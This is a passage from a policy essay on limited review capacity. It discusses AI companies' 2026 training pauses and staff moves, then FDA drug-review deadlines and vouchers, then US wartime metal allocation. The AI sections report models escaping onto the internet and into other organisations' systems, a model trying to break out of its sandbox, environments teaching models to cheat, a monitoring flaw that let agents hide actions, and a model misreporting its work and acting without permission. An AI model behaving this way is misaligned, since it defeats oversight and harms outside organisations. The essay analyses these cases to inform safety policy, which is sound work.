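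Why doesn't the industry merge some projects, perhaps into one international laboratory like CERN, or slow them down? The team with 60 review-days and five systems can give each system 12 days. With three systems, it could give each 20.

Brundage doesn't think it obviously follows that AI projects should merge or slow down. With less competition, merged projects might produce worse AI or lose the lead to an authoritarian country. Merging could also face legal and political barriers. A merged project might advance so much faster that the specialists would be no better off, because they would have fewer but more dangerous systems to check. He mentions narrower options, such as merging data-centre security but not products, or requiring companies to share what they learn about safety. AI systems may also take over some of the security work.

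OpenAI and Anthropic didn't merge anything in 2026, but both stopped some of their own work so that safety could catch up.

### How long the benefit of a pause lasts

Suppose five new systems arrive each month and each needs a 20-day review. That is 100 days of work for a team that can do 60 a month, so the backlog grows by 40 days a month. If nothing arrives for a month, the team can clear 60 days of backlog, but if systems then arrive at the old rate, the backlog returns to its old size in six weeks. The improvement lasts only if developers send three systems a month from then on, or if the team uses the pause to cut the average review to 12 days.

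Anthropic had this problem in the spring of 2026 with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever behaviour scores well. The company builds thousands of practice tasks into "environments", and a badly built environment can teach a model to cheat. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged.

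In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Its engineers rebuilt the review process while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. More than 10% had problems, and each of those had to pass a new check before going back into training. The pause was useful because it led to a better review process, but reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the checks missed some faulty environments altogether.

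### What the companies halted, and for how long

Most of the later halts came after models in training or testing got onto the internet or into other organisations' systems without permission.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, lifted one workload at a time | A safer way to execute code, and changes to some workloads |
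| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security fixes and no internet access in training |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Monitoring that blocks escape attempts, and new practices for outside testers |
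| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Similar monitoring, and for some a manual review |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's first halts were selective. Its biggest run was paused, but smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on customer products continued (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). The company had a further reason to hold back Astra. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, and under its own safety framework that meant slowing development until safeguards were ready (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 18 August many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, with safety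 and alignment work moving first (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September the large run had restarted and only some small experimental runs were still on hold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI began a much broader pause that included training and internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

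OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and outsiders have checked only part of the work. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

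The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished release candidate that was not among the paused models. In internal tests, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Shelving the release therefore gave reviewers one fewer model to test now, but it may give them several more later, because each new version will need its own tests.

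At the end of September, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough, before starting reinforcement learning on an advanced model. Several senior managers would review it, and any of them could veto the run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time, which puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers.

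### The people Anthropic moved

Anthropic began its largest known transfer of staff in April, before the July incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

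In a month of 20 working days, 150 engineers provide 3,000 days of work, 50 times what the three-person review team provides. Not all of that time can go to safety review, because an engineer who can secure a computing cluster may not know how to test whether a model is deceiving people. But many of the weaknesses that let models escape were ordinary security problems, which product engineers can quickly learn to fix. Halting product work can therefore free engineers to do the safety work that needs the least specialised skill, leaving the specialists more time for the rest.

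The delay in November came with another transfer of staff. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from training and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that the delay wasn't a response to any incident and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

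### Stopping the riskiest work or all of it

In the earlier example of ranking five systems, a selective halt averts more expected harm than review alone. With 60 review-days, the team could avert at most 28 units of expected harm. Suppose the company instead puts A and E on hold, the two systems that could do the most damage. Each would cause an expected 20 units of harm without review, so holding both averts 40 units. The team can then review B, C and D in 34 days, which averts another 26.2 units. The total is 66.2 units for as long as A and E stay on hold, and the team has 26 days left to begin reviewing A.

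Holding back all five systems would avert 72 units, only 5.8 more than holding back two, and users would lose the benefits of the other three. A general halt is hard to justify on these numbers.

However, a selective halt depends on knowing which work is risky. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor some other work that involved tools. Anthropic found that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. Both companies had ranked some important risks too low.

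OpenAI's selective halts in August also left weaknesses. The company had cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for routine jobs such as logging and checking passwords. It later had teams of AI agents look for ways to reach the internet, and they found flaws in almost every one of these services that gave them limited access (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). A company that doesn't know where its weaknesses are has a better case for halting all work of a certain kind, at least until it has looked for them.

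Stopping a large training run frees chips, which a company can use for monitoring or for agents that search for security flaws, while stopping product work frees engineers but not necessarily the chips that serve customers. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no figure, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the paused runs.

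A very broad halt can also stop safety reviews. When Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, the testers couldn't examine them during the pause. If a halt blocks all access to the models for ten working days, a three-person review team loses up to 30 review-days unless it can write tests or study old records. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving its safety work to the secure systems first.

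### Whether waiting teaches anything

Halting a project has option value only if the company will know more when it restarts. Economists disagree about when that happens.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises output in many industries but might turn out to be very harmful. An industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident that the technology is safe, so the best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't pay for all of the damage will adopt it too fast.

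In their main model, this confidence comes with time, regardless of how widely people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the conclusion depends on this assumption. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slower adoption means slower learning. It may then be better to adopt sooner and respond to the problems that appear, particularly if society can reverse the decision.

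A made-up example shows how much the assumption matters. A system has an 80% chance of being sound. If all customers use it, a sound system brings 10 units of benefit a month, and a faulty one does 60 units of harm. A month of use reveals whether it is sound, even if only a tenth of customers have it, and the company can then withdraw a faulty system completely. The table gives the expected total over two months, assuming the company makes the best choice in the second month.

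| First month | If time alone reveals the fault | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.0 | 0 |
| Release to a tenth of customers | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Release to everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If time alone reveals the fault, waiting is slightly better than a small release. If only use reveals it, waiting is the worst choice because the company learns nothing during the month. Even releasing to everyone is then better than waiting, as Gans's argument would suggest, but that depends on being able to undo the release. If a faulty system kept doing harm at the same rate after its withdrawal, releasing it to everyone would lose 8 units on average, while the small release would still gain 6.4.

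A small, reversible trial does well under both assumptions, and the companies did something similar internally. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly, a comparison that required running the models.

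The July incidents were also examples of learning by use, but the organisations whose systems the models broke into hadn't agreed to take part. Gans's case for moving quickly is much weaker when outsiders suffer the harm that the developer learns from, unless the developer has to compensate them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator that can't see what the developer is learning. They propose letting the developer work freely up to a limit, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. A developer that has become too optimistic then can't go very far without the regulator's agreement.

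OpenAI has since proposed something similar. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, which could change as confidence in safety methods grows. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Two models with the same score could therefore have very different abilities. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

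### What a company gives up by waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies have to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A company that does this alone may lose its lead. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. OpenAI has complained that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

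Pausing may set companies back less than they suggest. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, also quoted by thezvi, described OpenAI's August pause as ordinary self-interest, because models that hack their way out of containment are less useful and create legal risks. Altman said at the time that the pause would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon. OpenAI released Astra in September.

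Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or can check when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing.

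Delay can also leave customers with a less safe model, so a company has to compare the new model with whatever people will use in the meantime. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so they don't show how often Sol would do this for customers. Still, while Astra was held back, people kept using a model that seems to have been worse at respecting limits. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, did worse than the model customers already had, so shelving it kept them on the safer one.

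If people will use a rival's model instead, the comparison is harder, because the company may know little about how safe that model is. In September, Thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's restraint by not releasing another model at its top two levels until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. This would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting for both companies. Anthropic released a new version of Mythos six weeks later.

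Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more powerful. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading US developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would stop American companies from gaining on each other by skipping the wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months in most cases. If one 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead.

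## Drug review under deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since the 1990s. A deadline stops a reviewer from taking too long, unlike the compulsory waiting period Amodei wants for new AI models, which would stop a developer from moving too fast. Researchers can look up what later happened to the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline.

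### Fees in exchange for deadlines

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it as safe and effective. For the two decades before 1992, the agency had no deadline for making that decision. Critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which drugs it refused.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress and the groups that wanted faster reviews. Drug companies would pay fees, the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers, and the agency would aim to decide on standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. A drug gets priority if no satisfactory treatment exists or if it would significantly improve on drugs already for sale. Congress shortened the standard time to 10 months in 1997 and left the priority time at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*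 (2008). Critics said the law made the FDA too dependent on money from the companies it regulates.

The FDA is expected to meet these targets for nine applications in ten. No law requires it to, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that missing them could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that it needed for salaries. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

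The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can be longer than the target because the target is for a decision, not necessarily an approval. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending an application back, and the company then has to fix the problems and resubmit it. Because the new staff and the deadlines were introduced together, the faster reviews don't show how much each contributed.

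The same targets applied to offices that worked at very different speeds. In *An FDA Report Card*, Tabarrok looked at nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012 and found wide variation among the drug centre's 12 review divisions. A government inspector had reported in 2003 that the FDA had trouble moving staff to where the work was. One division could therefore be rushing to meet a deadline while another had time to spare.

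### What happened to drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used approval times going back to 1950 for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA hasn't approved before. After the 1992 law, approvals bunched shortly before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Their manufacturers were also more likely to stop selling some forms of them, such as a particular strength of tablet.

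FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, challenged the data that year, and the researchers replied with a corrected analysis. Carpenter then studied the question again with other colleagues, using data that covered a longer period.

The 2012 study first looked at the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting, relative to a statistical baseline. The table gives these ratios for standard applications.

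| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadline affected when the FDA approved drugs, because nothing about the drugs would have made month 10 special from 1997 onwards. However, under the 10-month deadline, the ratio was still high in month 13, and the fall just after month 10 was too small to be statistically clear. Priority drugs showed a similar peak in month six.

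The study's safety analysis covered 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| What happened later | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study | Range, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
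| Some forms of the drug discontinued | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 3% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would mean that about 18% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. But the range runs from about 4% to about 50%, so the problem could be slight or disastrous. Withdrawals are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

The larger study replicated the findings on withdrawals and black-box warnings, and also found more safety alerts for drugs approved close to the deadline. It replicated the finding on discontinued forms for standard drugs, but not for drugs in general.

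Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 study, in *Time Enough for Safety*, written with Schick and Lanthier. They write that the study left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After correcting these problems, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They had ties to the FDA, but that doesn't make them wrong about the data. Their result also doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless, because with so few withdrawals a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

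The bunching of approvals is therefore well supported, but the link to safety is plausible and unsettled. A later survey of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, also describes the connection cautiously, as "a potential link".

### Haste or difficulty

Even if the link is real, the deadlines may not have caused it. Difficult applications take longer, so many are still open when the deadline gets close. The drugs in those applications may also be more likely to cause problems later, however carefully the FDA reviews them.

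Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs. Sixty are easy cases, each with a 2% chance of a serious problem later, and the FDA approves them by month eight. The other 40 are hard cases, each with an 8% chance, and without a deadline the FDA would approve them between months nine and 14. A 10-month deadline moves all the hard cases into months nine and 10. The drugs approved just before the deadline are then four times as likely as the rest to have a serious problem, but the deadline has done no harm, because the expected number of drugs with serious problems is 4.4 with or without it.

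Now suppose haste raises the risk for the hard cases from 8% to 12%. The expected number of bad drugs rises to 6, so the deadline has caused 1.6 of them. The drugs approved just before the deadline are six times as likely to be bad as the rest. A researcher who sees only that ratio can't tell how much of it is due to haste.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already treated the same disease and how many approvals the company had won before. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. This should remove differences between, say, cancer drugs and antibiotics. The researchers accept that their design can't rule out differences that only the reviewers could see, such as a worrying result in one company's trial.

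A further check compared the deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in their reviews before 1992, and it gave similar results. This offers limited reassurance, because when reviews averaged 33 months, a drug approved in month 12 was a quick approval and so probably an easy case.

Drugs approved just after the deadline would make a better comparison, since they were presumably at least as difficult to review but the FDA no longer had a target to meet. If difficulty explained everything, they should have turned out at least as badly as drugs approved just before it. The main estimates, however, group them with drugs approved early.

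Some direct evidence points to haste. In the 2003 inspector's survey, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review. After the deadlines were introduced, drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Drugs approved close to the deadline seem to have been even less likely to do so, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the study's two models. If haste mainly harms the labels, the FDA might be approving the right drugs but giving doctors poor warnings about them.

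The agency also has an incentive to hurry. A missed deadline is visible to everyone the next day and puts the agency's funding at risk, while a bad approval may take years to discover and even then will be hard to trace to a rushed final month.

The deadlines may still have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. If 100 drugs each reach patients 14 months earlier, patients gain 1,400 drug-months of benefit. The 1.6 extra bad drugs in the example would have to do an average of 875 drug-months of harm each to cancel that out. But if the new staff account for most of the speedup and the deadlines saved only two months per drug, an average of 125 would be enough.

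### Selling a place in the queue

Priority review has also become more common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the average number of approvals with priority review more than doubled after the 1992 law. More than half of the products won approval with at least one special designation or through a faster route. Drugs may have improved, but when most products have some special status, that status does little to help reviewers decide which to review first.

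Until 2007, a drug could get priority review only on its own merits. Few companies develop drugs for diseases of the poor, because the patients can't pay much. In 2006, the economists David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffrey Moe proposed giving any company that won approval for such a drug a voucher for priority review of another drug. The company could use the voucher or sell it to another company. Congress adopted the idea for tropical diseases in 2007 and later extended it to rare childhood diseases.

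A voucher cuts the FDA's review target from 10 months to six. If a drug will sell $3 billion a year until its patent expires on a fixed date, launching four months sooner adds $1 billion in sales. A company might well pay hundreds of millions of dollars for that, and one voucher sold for $350 million in 2015. Because the buyer's money funds the prize, it costs taxpayers very little.

Using a voucher still takes up review capacity. A voucher is only worth using on a drug that doesn't qualify for priority on its merits, so every voucher moves a less urgent drug forward. The price reflects the sales the buyer expects to gain, not what patients lose by waiting. Ranking drugs by the harm from each day of delay could put the same drug last.

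Suppose an application takes 20 reviewer-months of work, which is two reviewers for 10 months. To finish in six months with a voucher, the FDA needs 3.3 reviewers, so it has to take 1.3 from other applications. Those applications lose eight reviewer-months of work over the six months. The FDA can make up that work over the next four months, when the voucher drug's two original reviewers are free, but that is too late for any application due before then. If the FDA still meets the deadlines for those applications, it will have reviewed them less carefully.

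The evidence that this happens comes mainly from the agency. In 2016, FDA officials told GAO that the vouchers strained its resources and made it harder to set priorities by public health need. The officials were in a good position to see the strain, but they did not measure how long other drugs waited. Companies that use a voucher pay an extra fee, which can eventually fund more reviewers, but the FDA can't use it to add trained reviewers within six months.

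### The National Priority Voucher of 2025

In June 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a much faster kind of voucher. The agency promised a decision in one or two months for products that served national priorities, including meeting urgent medical needs, lowering drug prices, and manufacturing drugs in the United States. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, notes that companies can't sell these vouchers and that each covers a single product. This prevents rich companies from buying a faster review, but it gives officials more power to choose who gets one.

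The first approval under the FDA's priority voucher program came on 9 December 2025, for an antibiotic called Augmentin XR (Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity*). By March the FDA had approved four products, all within two months, and rejected one, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. One of the four was a combination of two cancer drugs that had cut deaths in a late-stage trial by 54%.

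These approvals are weak evidence that the FDA can review any drug in two months, because reviewers already knew a lot about these products. The FDA first approved Augmentin XR in 2002. Another of the four was a higher dose of semaglutide, already a widely used weight-loss drug, and the two cancer drugs were already on the market separately. It is also much too early to look for withdrawals or new warnings.

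Companies complained that they couldn't tell how the FDA chose. Kinnari Patel of the RTW Institute, a think tank, told BioSpace that the commissioner's office really made the decision. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews, and critics worried that it would favour companies that had done what President Trump wanted, such as lowering their prices. BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* says Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to take back the voucher for its diabetes drug Tzield after the acting head of the drug centre interfered in the review. Her successor later confirmed the interference in a memo. Sanofi presumably thought it would do better in the ordinary queue.

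Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance. Wingrove and Abutaleb, in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, a French version of that report, count 22 vouchers and a dozen approvals, and say several drugs won approval at least eight months sooner. The FDA disputes that the programme has stopped, and told BioSpace, in *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, that work on the pilot was ongoing and career staff were still reviewing the products that held vouchers.

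Nine products remained in the programme. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* reports that they may return to standard reviews of 10 to 12 months. They include a psilocybin treatment for depression that Compass Pathways submitted three days before the news broke, expecting a faster review. Companies take a risk when they plan a launch around a place in the queue that depends on one official's support.

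The programme's value depends partly on whether it delayed drugs without vouchers. If the 12 approved drugs gained eight months each, the programme saved 96 drug-months. If 100 other drugs each waited one month longer as a result, it lost slightly more time than it saved. Checking this would require review times for the other drugs in the same divisions. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the programme the worst of both worlds, because it risked political influence while many of the drugs could have used other fast routes.

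### What carries over to AI review

According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians, the FDA reviews full reports of clinical studies and doesn't test drugs itself. Companies have already tried a drug on patients by the time they apply, so FDA reviewers mostly work with existing evidence, and a shorter deadline gives them less time to think about it. AI testers often have to design and run tests during the review, so a shorter deadline may also reduce the amount of evidence they have.

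The bigger difference is that a drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its date. The FDA may lose money for being late. American and British AI testing institutes cannot keep a model off the market, and under November's House bill a missed deadline would leave the developer free to release it. Reviewers would then have even more reason to finish on time than the FDA's do, and less chance to ask for another month when something looks wrong.

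A drug stays the same after approval, but doctors can still learn more about it, since rare side effects appear only once very large numbers of people take it. In 2016, the FDA warned that the side effects of fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that doctors had prescribed for decades, generally outweighed the benefits for patients with some common infections. An AI model, by contrast, keeps changing, so an approval would have to expire or cover only the version that reviewers tested.

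The bargain over fees could carry over to AI more easily. AI developers can afford to pay for reviewers, and fees would let capacity grow with the number of models. The FDA's experience suggests that the fees should depend on more than speed, because otherwise reviewers will learn that missing deadlines is the only mistake that threatens their budget.

An AI institute could also have a reviewer rate how difficult each model looks on the first day, a figure the FDA studies lacked. Researchers could later compare hurried reviews with unhurried ones of similar difficulty. Gathering enough reviews would take a long time, because even data on 337 drugs narrowed the effect on withdrawals only to between 1.5 and 32, and the US centre has far fewer evaluations to compare.

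## Allocating steel, copper and aluminium in the United States, 1941–1943

Top priority ratings spread much faster in the American war economy than special designations did at the FDA. In 1941 and 1942, the US government tried to direct scarce metal to the most important military work by rating orders. By the spring of 1942 the ratings had stopped working, and the government moved to fixed allotments of steel, copper and aluminium. The timing casts doubt on most histories of the period, which credit those allotments with a large part of the surge in weapons production that followed.

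### How preference ratings worked

The government began giving preference ratings to special military orders in the summer of 1940. The first ratings were A, B and C, each with ten levels, and A-1 was the highest. A supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order, even if the A-2 order had arrived first. *Defensive War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of the war, compares this to a queue in which anyone with a priority went straight to the front.

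Companies could pass their priority ratings on to their suppliers. If the Army gave a tank maker an A-1 contract, the tank maker could put A-1 on its own orders for steel, engines and bearings, and the engine maker could do the same. Otherwise the tank maker would have had top priority but no way to get parts. But each contractor decided for itself what it needed. Companies without a military contract had to apply for a rating, and in June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications a week arrived in Washington, for everything from motors to paint brushes.

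Ratings work well when only a few orders have them. If mills have 100 tons of steel and rated orders come to 20 tons, the rated buyers get all they need and everyone else shares the other 80.

### Why the top rating stopped meaning much

A rating gave an order its place in the queue but did not limit how much the buyer could order. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain that an official who gave every contract an A-1 rating avoided blame if one finished late. Contractors likewise tended to put A-1 on every subcontract. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them. The new grades let officials pick out a few urgent orders again, but nothing stopped too many orders from getting the top grades as well.

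In January 1942, President Roosevelt created the War Production Board, with Donald Nelson in charge. Every three months, one of its committees divided the supply of each metal among the main users. But the officials who issued ratings didn't keep within those amounts, and a rating had no expiry date. *Defensive War* says a rating was by then no more than a "hunting license".

The volume of orders made this much worse. Within six months of Pearl Harbor, Congress approved almost $100 billion of war spending. Military buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft makers. Some locomotive factories switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

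Some factories ran out of metal while others had far too much. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed ships to fight submarines. Scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly in the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials stopped arriving.

### How the same steel makes more finished products

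A country can use all its steel and still finish very little. Suppose the Navy wants 50 landing craft. Each needs a hull, an engine and a pump, and each of these parts takes one ton of steel. Three manufacturers place top-rated orders for 50 tons each, or 150 tons in total, but the mills have only 100.

Because all three orders have the same rating, the mills fill them roughly by date. The hull maker ordered early and gets everything it asked for, the engine maker gets 35 tons, and the pump maker gets the last 15. Under fixed allotments, each manufacturer gets 33 tons.

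| | Tons ordered | Tons received under ratings | Tons received under allotments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulls | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Engines | 50 | 35 | 33 |
| Pumps | 50 | 15 | 33 |
| **Finished landing craft** | | **15** | **33** |
| Tons of steel in parts with no match | | 55 | 0 |

The Navy might respond by giving pumps a new, higher rating. The pump maker would then get 50 tons and leave 50 for hulls and engines, enough for at most 25 landing craft. If the hull maker were still ahead of the engine maker, it would take the remaining 50 tons, and the Navy would have no finished craft.

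Ratings do less damage when orders are small and well mixed. If the mills filled these orders one ton at a time in random sequence, the Navy would get about 30 craft on average. Most of the loss in the table comes from filling large orders one after another.

Allotments also depend on planners knowing how much metal each product needs. If a planner wrongly believed that a hull took two tons, the manufacturers would get 50, 25 and 25 tons, and the Navy would get 25 craft, which is still better than 15.

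### Whether the military programme was possible

No system of allotments could have produced 50 landing craft from 100 tons of steel. In 1942, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two economists at the War Production Board, argued that the whole military programme likewise called for more than could be produced. Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets, an expert on measuring national income, led the committee's research section.

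The committee compared the programme with the country's income, labour and raw materials. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the committee's estimates from February 1942. The United States could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943, out of $125 billion. The schedules for 1942 had already reached $47 billion, and Nelson decided to try to meet them in full.

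The Board accepted that setting targets too high might push factories to do more, but concluded that impossible targets had become dangerous. Factories got ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones that had to go with them. High targets also seemed to justify new factories, which used up steel and copper but then couldn't get enough workers or materials to run.

By the autumn, the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion. The economists set out their case in a September report, which Nathan presented to the Board on 6 October. They proposed a new body to weigh military strategy together with economic and political needs. This would probably have given civilians more say over what the military ordered.

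General Brehon Somervell, who ran most of the Army's buying, was furious, according to HistoryNet. At Board meetings, generals and admirals defended their programmes and argued for cutting civilian production instead. Their argument had some merit, since civilian goods did use scarce metal. But going by the committee's February estimate of national income, a $115 billion programme would have left only about $10 billion for everything else, including food and clothing.

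After two weeks of argument, the military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production". On 12 November the Army cut its 1942 supply programme to $31 billion, half what it had wanted in February. It received about that amount, though the figure was easier to get right with only seven weeks of the year left. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) also connects the dispute to a key decision about how large the armed forces should be.

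According to *Full Tide of War*, industry produced about 10% more in 1942 than the $40 billion the economists had thought possible. The military services' programmes for that year had added up to about $60 billion, so the economists' estimate was much closer to actual output.

### From ratings to allotments

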